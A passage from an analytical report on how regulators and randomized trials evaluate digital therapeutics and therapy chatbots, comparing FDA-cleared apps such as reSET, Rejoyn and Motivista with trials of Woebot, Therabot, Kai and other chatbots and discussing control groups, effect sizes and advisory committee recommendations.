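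The formula also cannot determine $B$ when people disagree about whether a new belief is an improvement. It does not account for how the chatbot caused the change, so two products with the same outcomes get the same result even if one reasons with its users and the other deceives them. Nor does it specify who estimates $p$. A company selling the product will tend to estimate it high, and without trials or harm reports, a regulator has little evidence to correct the estimate.

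## The trials behind authorized digital therapeutics

The FDA has trial evidence for one group of products, the scripted programs that doctors prescribe for psychiatric disorders. Most belong to a single device type, which the agency created in 2017 when it authorized reSET, a program for addiction. The rules for that type, and the trials that makers ran to meet them, are the best guide to how much evidence the FDA has accepted as enough.

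### The special controls for computerized therapy

The rules are in section 882.5801 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Title 21* (2026) still listed in July 2026. As FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (2025) reproduces the text, the type covers prescription-only software that delivers a computerized version of behavioral therapy for a specific condition. Patients use it alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The devices are class II, and their makers have to meet these special controls:

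1. Clinical data must describe a validated model of behavioral therapy for the disorder.
2. Clinical data must also validate that model "as implemented by the device".
3. The maker must describe the software in detail in two specifications, one for requirements and one for design. It must also verify and validate the software, analyze its hazards, and show that it implements the therapy model effectively.
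4. Labels for patients and physicians must contain instructions with images and a list of compatible devices.
5. Both labels must warn that the device is not a stand-alone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication.
6. The physician's label must summarize the clinical testing.

A maker can meet the first control with published research on a therapy that humans deliver. The second requires data on the product itself, so evidence that cognitive behavioral therapy works is not enough. But the regulation sets no minimum effect and doesn't mention randomization, sham controls or follow-up. FDA reviewers decide those matters case by case.

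A chatbot sold directly to the public as a substitute for a therapist doesn't fit this type. It isn't prescription-only, and its maker could hardly label it as unsuitable for use on its own. The maker would probably have to ask the FDA to create a new type through the De Novo route.

The controls also reflect the risks of scripted software. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a slide deck for the agency's 2025 advisory meeting, lists three: treatment that doesn't work while the condition gets worse, software failure that delays access, and misuse. Harmful advice is not on the list, presumably because reviewers can read every lesson before release. For generative AI, the deck adds three hazards: missing a crisis, overlooking a physical illness that looks like a mental one, and giving wrong or inadequate therapeutic guidance. It suggests an escalation plan and automatic emergency detection for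 the first, but has only question marks in the column for ways to control the other two.

### What the FDA looks for in a trial

In its briefing paper for the same meeting, the FDA describes the trial it expects. The study should be prospective, meaning that investigators set it up before collecting the data. They should choose outcome measures that capture an improvement patients would notice, and write down beforehand how they will analyze the results. The trial's length should suit the disorder, because a few weeks may be enough for an acute problem but not for a chronic one.

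The sham or active control that the FDA favors has to account for more than the placebo response. Many people join a trial when they feel unusually bad and would have felt better a month later anyway, and regular calls from research staff may also help. A good control group experiences all of these effects, so the remaining difference between the groups is due to the therapy.

That only works if participants and staff don't know who has which product. The agency therefore expects makers to train staff the same way for both groups, and to have someone independent check the blinding procedures before the main trial begins. These expectations appear in a discussion document, and the three trials below met them to different degrees.

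| | reSET | Rejoyn | Motivista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Substance use disorder | Major depression | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia |
| Authorized | 2017 | March 2024 | July 2026 |
| Route | De Novo | 510(k), compared with reSET | 510(k), compared with Rejoyn |
| Treatment period in the trial | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |
| People randomized | 507 | 386 | 457 |
| Control group | Usual counseling | App with a memory game about shapes | App with similar daily tasks |

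### reSET and the problem of prizes

According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes, the control group in the reSET trial received usual treatment, an estimated four to six hours of counseling a week. The reSET group had two fewer hours of counseling and worked through computer lessons on skills such as avoiding triggers and coping with thoughts about drugs. In weeks 9 to 12, 29.7 percent of the reSET group were abstinent, compared with 16.0 percent of the control group. The reSET group also had a lower dropout rate, 27.8 percent compared with 36.5 percent.

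The trial was not blinded, and the groups differed in more than the lessons. Only people in the reSET group could win prizes for finishing lessons and passing drug tests. Most prizes were worth about a dollar, though a few reached \$80 to \$100. Rewarding people for staying off drugs is itself a treatment, called contingency management. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the prizes, and the FDA had the maker disclose that nobody had evaluated reSET without the prizes.

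The analysis also counted missing results as failures. This is a sensible precaution against overstating the benefit of a product whose users drop out, but in this trial the control group lost more people. Part of the gap in abstinence could therefore come from reSET keeping people in the program, rather than from less drug use among those who stayed. Keeping people in treatment is useful, and the FDA accepted it as a separate benefit.

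People whose main drug was an opioid did worse with reSET. At the end of treatment, 5.7 percent of those who used it were abstinent, compared with 15.9 percent of those who got usual treatment. The subgroup had only 108 people and the result could be a fluke, but the FDA excluded such patients from the authorized use because of it. The maker later released reSET-O for opioid use disorder. Scott lists its purpose as keeping patients in treatment that includes medication, with no claim about abstinence. If the trial had not broken down results by drug, doctors would have seen an average benefit of nearly 14 percentage points and had no warning about opioid users.

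### Rejoyn and the missed threshold

Rejoyn is a phone app for adults with depression who already take an antidepressant. Each of its 18 sessions combines a short lesson based on cognitive behavioral therapy with a memory exercise, in which the user sees a series of faces and recalls their expressions. The sham app used in its trial showed shapes instead of faces and had no lessons. Rejoyn's developer, Otsuka, describes the trial in a summary that the FDA published with its clearance letter.

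The primary endpoint was the change over six weeks on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, a 60-point depression rating on which participants averaged about 28 at the start. In the planned primary analysis, the Rejoyn group improved by 9.03 points and the sham group by 7.25. The difference was 1.78 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.60 points in Rejoyn's favor to 0.05 points against it. The p-value was 0.0568, above the preset threshold of 0.049, so the trial missed its primary endpoint.

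That primary analysis left out 32 of the 386 randomized participants because they had never completed a session or had no later depression score. A second analysis included everyone, estimated the missing scores, and found a difference of 2.12 points (p = 0.0211). Statisticians usually prefer to include everyone, so the second analysis is legitimate, but investigators name one primary analysis in advance so that they can't pick the better of two afterwards. Patients' own ratings of their depression also favored Rejoyn, by 1.58 points on a different scale in the primary population, as did clinicians' overall impressions. Neither of these two results was adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The data suggest a small real effect, with a fair chance that it is too small to matter to most patients.

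The sham group, who did a task that involved remembering shapes, improved about four-fifths as much as the Rejoyn group. Like the Rejoyn users, they were taking antidepressants, and some would have recovered without any app. If Otsuka had reported only that its users improved by nine points, the product would have looked several times better than it was.

Even this sham was imperfect. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*, the trial's protocol, describes it as matched to Rejoyn for time, attention and expected benefit. But *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* explains that a sham session consisted only of the shapes task, while a Rejoyn session included the faces task, a lesson and an activity. The matching apparently covered only the memory games, so some of the 1.78 points could come from the extra time and variety in Rejoyn sessions.

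Otsuka also overstates some results in its summary. It concludes that the effect was larger in people who completed at least 12 sessions, but at six weeks their advantage over the sham group was 1.74 points, slightly less than in the full primary analysis. The claim that the benefit lasted longer in this group has more support, because by week 10 the advantage had shrunk to 1.03 points among all participants but was still 1.78 among those who completed 12 sessions. However, people who finish a course may differ from those who give up, and randomization doesn't protect against this when only finishers are compared.

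In a further analysis devised after the trial, the investigators compared the share of people who improved by at least eight points, one estimate of a change that patients would find meaningful. That share was 50.3 percent with Rejoyn and 44.9 percent with the sham. A doctor would therefore need to prescribe the app to about 19 people for one more to improve that much, and the range of uncertainty includes the possibility of no benefit.

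### Motivista

Negative symptoms of schizophrenia are losses, such as low motivation, less pleasure and withdrawal from other people. Motivista, made by Click Therapeutics, treats them with 44 lessons and 17 goals over 16 weeks, alongside antipsychotic medication. FDA (2026) cleared it on July 30, and it has the strongest published trial of the three.

The control app was designed for a similar amount of daily use and had its own lessons and check-ins. On a nine-item interview scale of motivation and pleasure, the Motivista group improved by 6.8 points and the control group by 4.2. The difference was 2.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0), with a p-value of 0.0003 against a planned threshold of 0.05. Fifty-seven people had no later score, but analyses that estimated the missing scores supported the same conclusion.

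People in the control group used their app more, on 71.5 percent of days compared with 61.1 percent for the Motivista group. They seem to have found it believable, and time spent with an app can't explain why the Motivista group did better. Motivista also appears to be harder to stick with, since about half of its users met the trial's standard for completing treatment as planned, compared with two-thirds of the control group.

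Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reports an effect size of 0.36 and a "62% relative improvement". The second figure is the 2.6-point difference divided by the control group's 4.2 points, which makes a modest effect sound large. Rejoyn's record gives no effect size, but the confidence interval allows a rough estimate. For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people,

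$$SD \approx \frac{\text{width of the 95\% interval}}{3.92\,\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}}.$$

For Motivista, this gives a standard deviation of about 7.1 points and an effect size of 0.36, which matches the reported value. For Rejoyn's primary analysis, it gives about 8.8 points and an effect size of 0.20. A randomly chosen Motivista user would have improved more than a randomly chosen control user about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for Rejoyn. If the treatment had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

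The evidence on harm is much thinner. None of the 228 people who used Motivista had a serious adverse event attributed to it. When an event doesn't occur in $n$ people, its rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which here is one user in 76. Seven Motivista users and four control users reported suicidal thoughts or behavior during the trial, too few to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The investigators also excluded people who had recently been actively suicidal, so the trial can't show how the app affects them.

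One participant's psychotic symptoms flared up twice while he was using Motivista. The investigator judged both episodes possibly related to the app because of their timing. The company judged them unrelated and typical of the illness, and a single patient's case can't show which judgment is right.

The evidence is also limited for the youngest adults. Only four participants were aged 18 to 21, but the FDA cleared the app from age 18. Click argued that schizophrenia has the same symptoms and course at that age and that younger patients respond similarly to treatment. This argument is reasonable for a fixed set of lessons, but the trial did not establish it.

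### How comparison with an earlier product affects the bar

Rejoyn and Motivista both reached the market through 510(k) comparisons, Rejoyn with reSET as its predicate and Motivista with Rejoyn. reSET treats addiction, Rejoyn depression, and Motivista schizophrenia, and there is no common scale for comparing abstinence from cocaine with motivation in schizophrenia. Both makers dealt with this by describing the products more generally, as computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders. They attributed the differences in content to the different patients and argued that those differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

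Comparison on such general terms could lower the standard of evidence. reSET's trial was unblinded and combined the lessons with prizes, and Rejoyn's trial missed its primary endpoint. A company with a new depression app can now cite Rejoyn and argue that a difference of about two points is enough. The clearance letter doesn't discuss the missed endpoint, so later applicants can't tell whether the FDA relied on the second analysis, the agreement between several scales, or the app's low risk.

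The special controls have worked against this. Each maker has to validate the therapy as its own device delivers it, so none of the three could rely on its predecessor's trial. The trials also improved with each product. The first was an unblinded comparison, the second used a sham control and fell just short of a positive result, and the third used a closely matched control and had a clear result. Three products are too few to call this a trend, and no written rule would stop the next maker from running a weaker study. The most important question about a therapy chatbot's 510(k) application may therefore be whether the FDA keeps requiring clinical data on the device itself.

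### Proof after listing in Germany

Germany lets some app makers supply the proof later. Under a 2019 law, public health insurers pay for apps in an official directory of digital health applications (DiGA), maintained by the federal drug and device regulator, BfArM. Every app in it must already be a legally marketed medical device, so BfArM mainly decides whether insurers should pay.

A maker that has a suitable study can apply for a permanent listing. One that doesn't can apply for a 12-month provisional listing, which requires preliminary data and a plan for a full study by an independent institution. BfArM can extend this period by up to 12 months. Insurers pay for the app during the provisional listing, and if the study fails to show a benefit, BfArM removes the app from the directory. It has removed several apps, and some makers have withdrawn their own.

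These removals show that a regulator can enforce a deadline for evidence when payment depends on it. A removed app may still stay on the market, because its status as a medical device is a separate matter. The scheme's evidence requirement is also easier to meet than that of the FDA's sham-controlled trials. A maker has to show that patients who use the app do better than patients who don't, and the benefit can be in how patients manage their care rather than in their symptoms. In such a comparison, much of the improvement in Rejoyn's sham group could have counted in the app's favor.

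Provisional listing suits products whose worst outcome is usually a year or two of wasted payments. It would suit an autonomous therapy chatbot less well. If Europe places such chatbots in class III, its highest-risk group, they couldn't enter the directory, which is limited to lower classes.

### UpDoc and the rules behind the conversation

The FDA cleared UpDoc, a conversational insulin app, in December 2025 without a clinical trial. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, a dose calculator. The clearance summary states that "No clinical testing was performed" (FDA, 2025). The company instead tested the software, its security, and whether patients and clinicians could use it without dangerous mistakes.

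A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken to the app by speaking, chatting or typing. A separate clinical component calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. By default, it can't change a dose by more than 20 percent at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

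Reviewers could therefore examine the risky part, checking that a given set of readings always led to the right dose, without predicting everything the conversational part might generate. The remaining danger is mostly that the app mishears or misrecords something, such as by recording a reading of 70 as 170. That could still hurt someone, but testers can look for that specific failure. The clearance lets the company make certain later changes without a new application, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires each change to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

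The decision summary describes a "Conversation Service" and voice or text interactions but never mentions a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the description of UpDoc as the first medical software with patient-facing language models comes from the company's own June 2026 announcement. The clearance is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would review a language model whose words are the treatment.

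A therapy developer could copy part of the design. A language model might identify what a user is worried about and choose from exercises that clinicians had written, with fixed rules for emergencies. Reviewers could read the exercises and test the rules, and a trial of the program would resemble Rejoyn's. But users would lose much of what attracts them to chatbots, which is getting a reply to what they have just said. If the model rephrased an exercise or discussed how it went, it would again be generating treatment.

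### Why the evidence doesn't carry over to generated text

The reSET trial tested a program on desktop computers, while the company planned to sell a phone app. Because the program's content was fixed, the FDA could rely on a side-by-side comparison of the lessons instead of asking for a second trial. The comparison showed that the content was equivalent, so the agency could reasonably conclude that people would benefit from reading the same lesson on a smaller screen. Two chatbots can't be compared this way because neither has a finished set of lessons, and even one chatbot can give different advice to two users with the same problem.

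A reviewer can find a harmful sentence in a scripted program by reading the script. A chatbot can produce many different conversations, and each user sees only a sample of them. A trial can measure their average effect, but it provides much less information about rare, dangerous replies. Suppose one reply in a million encourages self-harm. A trial in which 200 people each receive 500 replies has only about a 10 percent chance of including even one such reply. If a million people then use the chatbot as much as the trial participants did, it will produce about 500 of them.

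Generated therapy can still be tested. Human therapists also improvise, and researchers have run randomized trials of psychotherapy for decades by training therapists to follow a manual and checking recordings of their sessions. A well-controlled trial of a chatbot would be good evidence of that version's average effect on similar patients. The evidence would become less relevant if the company changed the underlying model or the instructions, because the range of conversations would change too. A company can't reasonably cite Rejoyn or Motivista as evidence that its chatbot works on the grounds that all three use cognitive behavioral techniques.

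All three products were additions to care from a clinician, and most participants in the reSET trial used the program mainly at their clinic. In the Rejoyn trial, staff held video or phone visits every two weeks, called in the weeks between, and reminded people who had missed sessions. Participants completed about 15 of the 18 sessions on average. Someone who downloads a chatbot and tells nobody gets none of that support, so the trials would be weak evidence of how it would affect them, even if it delivered Rejoyn's lessons word for word.

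The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers other kinds of evidence for generative devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), makers would first run laboratory tests on the finished product, not just on the foundation model inside it. Depending on the risk, they would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, listed here from least to most rigorous: testing on past patients' data, running the device alongside normal care with its output hidden, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. The paper does not change policy, and the FDA has not yet decided which ideas to adopt.

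For open-ended answers, the paper suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. That could work well for a question like whether chest pain needs emergency care, where experts can usually agree on a good answer. In therapy, a panel can judge whether a reply is safe and sounds skillful, but the patient may still be just as depressed six weeks later. Even if patients improved, that wouldn't show that the chatbot's replies were the cause, since the sham group in the Rejoyn trial improved by more than seven points without any therapeutic lessons. Of these methods, only a controlled trial of the chatbot itself could establish that it treats depression.

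## Clinical trials of therapy and coaching chatbots

Researchers have tested therapy chatbots in randomized trials since 2017, first scripted ones and more recently ones that generate their replies. People who get a chatbot often report less depression afterwards than people who get nothing. The advantage is usually smaller or absent when the comparison is with people who get another chatbot or a human-led group, though one large trial is a partial exception. The evidence is weaker on anxiety, coaching and especially harm.

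### Woebot

The first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot tested Woebot, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, recruited 70 students who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. They assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and sent the other 36 a link to a government ebook about depression in college students. Afterwards, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 and the ebook group 13.7 on the PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire that measures depression severity from 0 to 27 (effect size 0.44). Anxiety scores did not differ reliably between the groups.

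An ebook is a weak comparison for Woebot, which messaged its users every day or two and had about 12 conversations with each of them. In the ebook group, 31 percent dropped out before the second set of questionnaires, compared with 9 percent of Woebot users, so the researchers had to estimate many of the scores they were comparing. The students all knew which product they had, and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. The trial is decent evidence that two weeks with an engaging program does more for students' mood than a link to an ebook, at least by their own ratings.

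Woebot followed a decision tree. Users could type replies, but it used language processing only to choose the next branch. It told new users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person, and that a psychologist was monitoring the conversations but not in real time. The Woebot trial is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that compose their own replies, as are the trials of the scripted programs that the FDA has authorized.

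Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025 without having obtained FDA approval. Its trials had not given the company enough of an advantage over competitors that never sought approval.

### Therabot

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, uses generative AI to write its replies. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work, described its development to the FDA's advisers in November 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but got unsafe or ineffective responses. Experts then wrote new training conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy.

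Heinz and colleagues tested the chatbot Therabot against a waitlist. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from the team's own research center, reports that they recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, the 106 people who got Therabot received daily prompts to use it, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. The other 104 got access after eight weeks.

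At four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waitlist, according to Psychiatric News (2025). *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites effect sizes for Therabot of 0.627 to 0.903 across the three conditions. Even the lowest is about three times the estimate of 0.20 for the depression app Rejoyn. But Rejoyn's trial used a sham app as the control and Therabot's used a waitlist, so these figures can't establish which product works better.

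Publicity for the Therabot trial used larger numbers. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51 percent average reduction in depression symptoms. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports reductions of 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for eating disorder symptoms. These percentages compare users with their own starting scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. On the PHQ-9 at four weeks, the waitlist group, which had received nothing, improved 43 percent as much as the Therabot group. Dartmouth also describes the participants as diagnosed, whereas Psychiatric News describes their symptoms as self-reported.

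Users rated their trust in Therabot and their communication with it as comparable to working with a mental health professional. Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that during the trial, staff monitored every message in near real time and intervened clinically when needed. A classifier sorted messages by risk to flag possible crises, and staff carried out risk assessments. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a clinical team.

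The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registration, Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. The exclusion was a sensible precaution for a first trial, but it meant the trial couldn't test how Therabot affects the people a bad reply could hurt most.

### How a waitlist enlarges the effect

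A waitlist corrects for natural recovery but not for the attention and hope that come with having an app. Let $N$ be the natural improvement, $A$ the improvement from attention, reminders and hope, and $T$ the improvement from the therapy itself. Waiting may also hold people back by some amount $W$. Someone who expects an app in eight weeks may put off looking for a therapist, or may rate their mood lower out of disappointment. The two kinds of trial then measure different things:

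$$\text{chatbot} - \text{waitlist} = (N+A+T)-(N-W) = A+T+W$$

$$\text{chatbot} - \text{sham} = (N+A+T)-(N+A) = T$$

Suppose that attention and hope improve PHQ-9 depression scores by 1.5 points, the therapy itself improves them by 1 point, and being on a waitlist worsens them by half a point. The chatbot would then beat the waitlist by 3 points, but beat a sham that provides the same attention and hope by only 1. If the standard deviation is 6, the chatbot's effect size would be 0.5 in the waitlist trial and 0.17 in the sham trial.

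Defenders of waitlist controls can reply that $A$ is a real benefit. Someone who feels better because an app checked in every morning has still been helped, and in a city with a six-month queue for therapy, the realistic alternative is waiting. This is a fair argument for offering people something, but a weaker one for letting a company claim that its therapy works, since a cheaper and safer app might provide the same attention. The hope an app inspires may also fade once it is no longer new.

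The realistic alternative has changed too, because people on a waiting list can use ChatGPT. A trial can keep its control group untreated only by asking participants not to use it, as Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*.

### Trials with other comparisons

Several later trials used other comparison groups or longer treatment periods. Their depression results are below, beside Therabot's.

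| Chatbot | People | Treatment period | Comparison | Result for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 | 4 weeks with prompts | Waitlist | 3.5 points better |
| ChatMind | 147 | 3 weeks | No treatment | Better, effect size 0.47 |
| ChatMind | 147 | 3 weeks | ChatGPT | No significant difference, effect size 0.03 |
| Kai | 995 | 12 weeks | Waitlist | 2.0 points better |
| Kai | 995 | 12 weeks | Group therapy | No significant difference |
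| Wysa | 76 | 12 weeks | Control group, also awaiting therapy | Almost identical change |
| Maternal health chatbot | 400 | 12 months | Monthly children's books | No significant difference |

The most revealing comparison comes from a small pilot trial by Kuta and colleagues. They recruited adults online who were not in psychiatric treatment and divided them into three groups. The first was to have nine sessions with ChatMind, a generative chatbot that leads users through solution-focused therapy, a short treatment that focuses on small next steps. The second was to have nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third got nothing.

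Compared with no treatment, the effect size on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, was 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. More people finished all their sessions with ChatGPT (62 percent) than with ChatMind (39 percent).

A general-purpose model may already provide most of the benefit, with the specialized design adding little. Or both groups may have improved because they had something to do and expected it to work. The trial can't separate these explanations, because neither chatbot was a sham. With groups of 44 and 60, the margin of error on the comparison between the chatbots is also roughly 0.4 in either direction, so a modest advantage for either remains possible. If the trial had compared ChatMind only with no treatment, the result would have looked like evidence for its therapy program,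 but the improvement in the ChatGPT group removes most of that support.

The largest of these trials tested Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. On a 21-point anxiety questionnaire, the Kai group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group (95 percent confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than the waitlist group. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, the Kai group improved by 1.99 points more than the waitlist group but did not differ from the therapy group after statistical adjustment, according to HCPLive. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were similar in all three groups.

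The chatbot outperformed group therapy on anxiety by almost the same margin as it outperformed the waitlist. Group therapy did no better than waiting, even though licensed psychologists led 90-minute sessions every week. Either this course of therapy suited these students badly or something else kept it from working. Because the group therapy had no measurable effect, the chatbot's advantage over it is about as informative as its advantage over the waitlist.

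The apparent size of Kai's effect also depends on the measure. Among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9 percent of the Kai group fell below the cutoff, compared with 14.4 percent in group therapy and 9.8 percent on the waitlist. A remission rate includes everyone who crosses the cutoff, even people who started just above it, so the average difference is a better guide to how much people changed. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, a related paper on a trial with the same three arms, gives starting standard deviations of 4.86 for anxiety and 5.16 for depression. With those figures, Kai's effect size against the waitlist is about 0.44 for anxiety and 0.39 for depression, both below the range that Heinz and colleagues found for Therabot.

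Average starting scores in the related paper were mild, below 8 on both scales, so results like these can't be assumed to hold for major depression. Dolan (2026) notes in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai's maker. According to a university release on EurekAlert!, Kai had a human support team on call around the clock. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* points out that about 35 percent of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, which weakens the finding that the benefits lasted.

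As a side effect, students who used Kai became less likely to say that they intended to seek traditional therapy. This may spare students with mild exam stress therapy they don't need, but it could delay treatment for those whose condition is getting worse. A 12-week average of symptom scores would hardly reflect such a delay.

Patients already in the health system are harder to study than volunteers. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers offered Wysa, another therapy chatbot, to people waiting for talking therapy from Britain's National Health Service. They invited 625 patients, and 99 agreed. Trials that recruit through app advertisements don't include the kind of patient who turns down such an offer. The researchers randomized 76 patients and lost touch with 30. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without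 it, but too few people finished the trial to rule out a useful benefit.

### What the pooled results add

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 meta-analysis that pooled the results of 20 randomized trials of generative AI. The average effect size for depression was 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. Under a more cautious statistical method, the interval included zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and two at low risk.

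Other reviews give higher figures. Most were completed too early to include Kuta and colleagues' trial, and each covers different products. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies and finds an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost no effect on anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, reports an effect of 0.43 on depression. That average includes scripted chatbots and ones that select prewritten replies. The estimate for generative chatbots alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

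The choice of control group matters here as well. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reports an effect of 0.41 on depression among university students against inactive or low-intensity controls. It finds no reliable benefit against active conversational controls, but very few studies make that comparison. The estimate comes from two comparisons, and its interval runs from a large advantage for the chatbot to a large disadvantage.

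The 0.21 figure is an average across trials, not the effect of any particular chatbot. In the November meta-analysis, about 63 percent of the variation between depression results reflected real differences among the trials rather than chance. Some products may work well and others not at all, so a company can't cite the average as evidence for its own chatbot, and a critic can't cite it to dismiss a chatbot with a good trial. Researchers are also still working out what a fair comparison would be. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, March 2026) is a plan for reviewing the control groups that such trials use.

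### Coaching

Coaching should be easier to test than therapy in one respect, because many of its goals are behaviors, such as daily steps, that can be counted regardless of how the user feels about the app. But the evidence on conversational coaching is limited. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* lists a 2025 pilot of 36 people by Oh and colleagues, in which those who kept talking to a chatbot were more physically active than the control group. A pilot that small can show that people will use a chatbot, but if the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on an effect size would be about 0.65 either way, which is too wide to show how much the chatbot changes their habits.

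*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger trial of a generative chatbot for maternal health, which seems closer to coaching than to therapy. The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a young infant. Half got the chatbot, and the other half got a children's book every month. After a year, the groups did not differ significantly in postpartum checkups, use of effective contraception, hours of sleep or emergency visits.

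Anxiety and depression did not differ either. The confidence interval for depression excludes a benefit of more than about one point on the PHQ-9, so this trial, unlike Wysa's, was large enough to rule out a substantial average effect. However, participants didn't have to be depressed to enroll, so many had little room to improve. The result counts against giving such a chatbot to every new parent to prevent distress, but it is weaker evidence about giving one to parents who are already depressed.

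Kai's trial is more encouraging for coaching. Students who used Kai gained more than either of the other groups in well-being and life satisfaction, the outcomes a coaching company would promise. But the students rated these outcomes themselves.

Companies often cite engagement instead, since they can measure it without a trial. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of engagement, and several of its authors were from the company Limbic. Engagement is necessary for a program to work, but it isn't evidence of benefit. In the maternal health trial, people who used the chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious. Anxious people may have used the chatbot more often, or the conversations may have made them more anxious. Kai's users improved more if they felt a bond with it,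 but feeling better could also have led them to form that bond.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it would want for a hypothetical prescription chatbot for major depression. Adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy would use it on their own at home. The committee's advice doesn't bind the agency, but it is the most detailed public indication so far of what the FDA might require of a trial.

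The members doubted that waitlists were suitable controls and wanted stronger comparisons. They also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, so that participants would resemble real patients. In addition to the PHQ-9, they wanted trials to measure daily functioning, patient-reported outcomes, and false negatives, meaning safety problems that the device missed. They thought generative AI might also need new measures, such as one for whether it delivers therapy consistently.

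Including riskier patients makes a trial more useful but also more dangerous. The committee proposed proceeding in stages, starting with clinicians overseeing the device. On that view, Therabot's heavily monitored trial was a reasonable first stage, and the missing evidence would come from later trials in which staff gradually reduce their monitoring.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members also called for high-quality trials by independent investigators "over a substantial duration of time" when asked about selling the device without a prescription, which they considered much riskier. They did not specify how long the trials should last. For people who already had a diagnosis, members would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression, and only if the maker could verify the diagnosis and show that the device worked as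 well as it did under supervision. If the device also diagnosed people, its diagnoses would have to agree closely with clinicians', and it would have to rule out physical causes. A version that diagnosed and treated several conditions would have to meet the highest standard.

That last view conflicts with how Jacobson thinks such products should develop. He warned the committee against tying approvals to a single diagnosis, because patients often have several conditions, and against making the devices prescription-only. By contrast, Diana Zuckerman of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research argued that makers should have to run randomized trials through the De Novo or premarket approval routes, and that no device for major depression should be available over the counter. Her strongest point was that the hypothetical patient, who had refused therapy, might well ignore a warning label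 telling him to see a professional.

Both views have merit. Therapists treat depression and anxiety together, and a chatbot that had to stop whenever a user mentioned a second problem would be of little use. But a trial in people with depression doesn't show that the chatbot can recognize when low mood is the start of bipolar disorder. A trial could enroll people with overlapping conditions and report the results for each condition, which would answer Jacobson's objection without assuming that evidence for one condition applies to the others.

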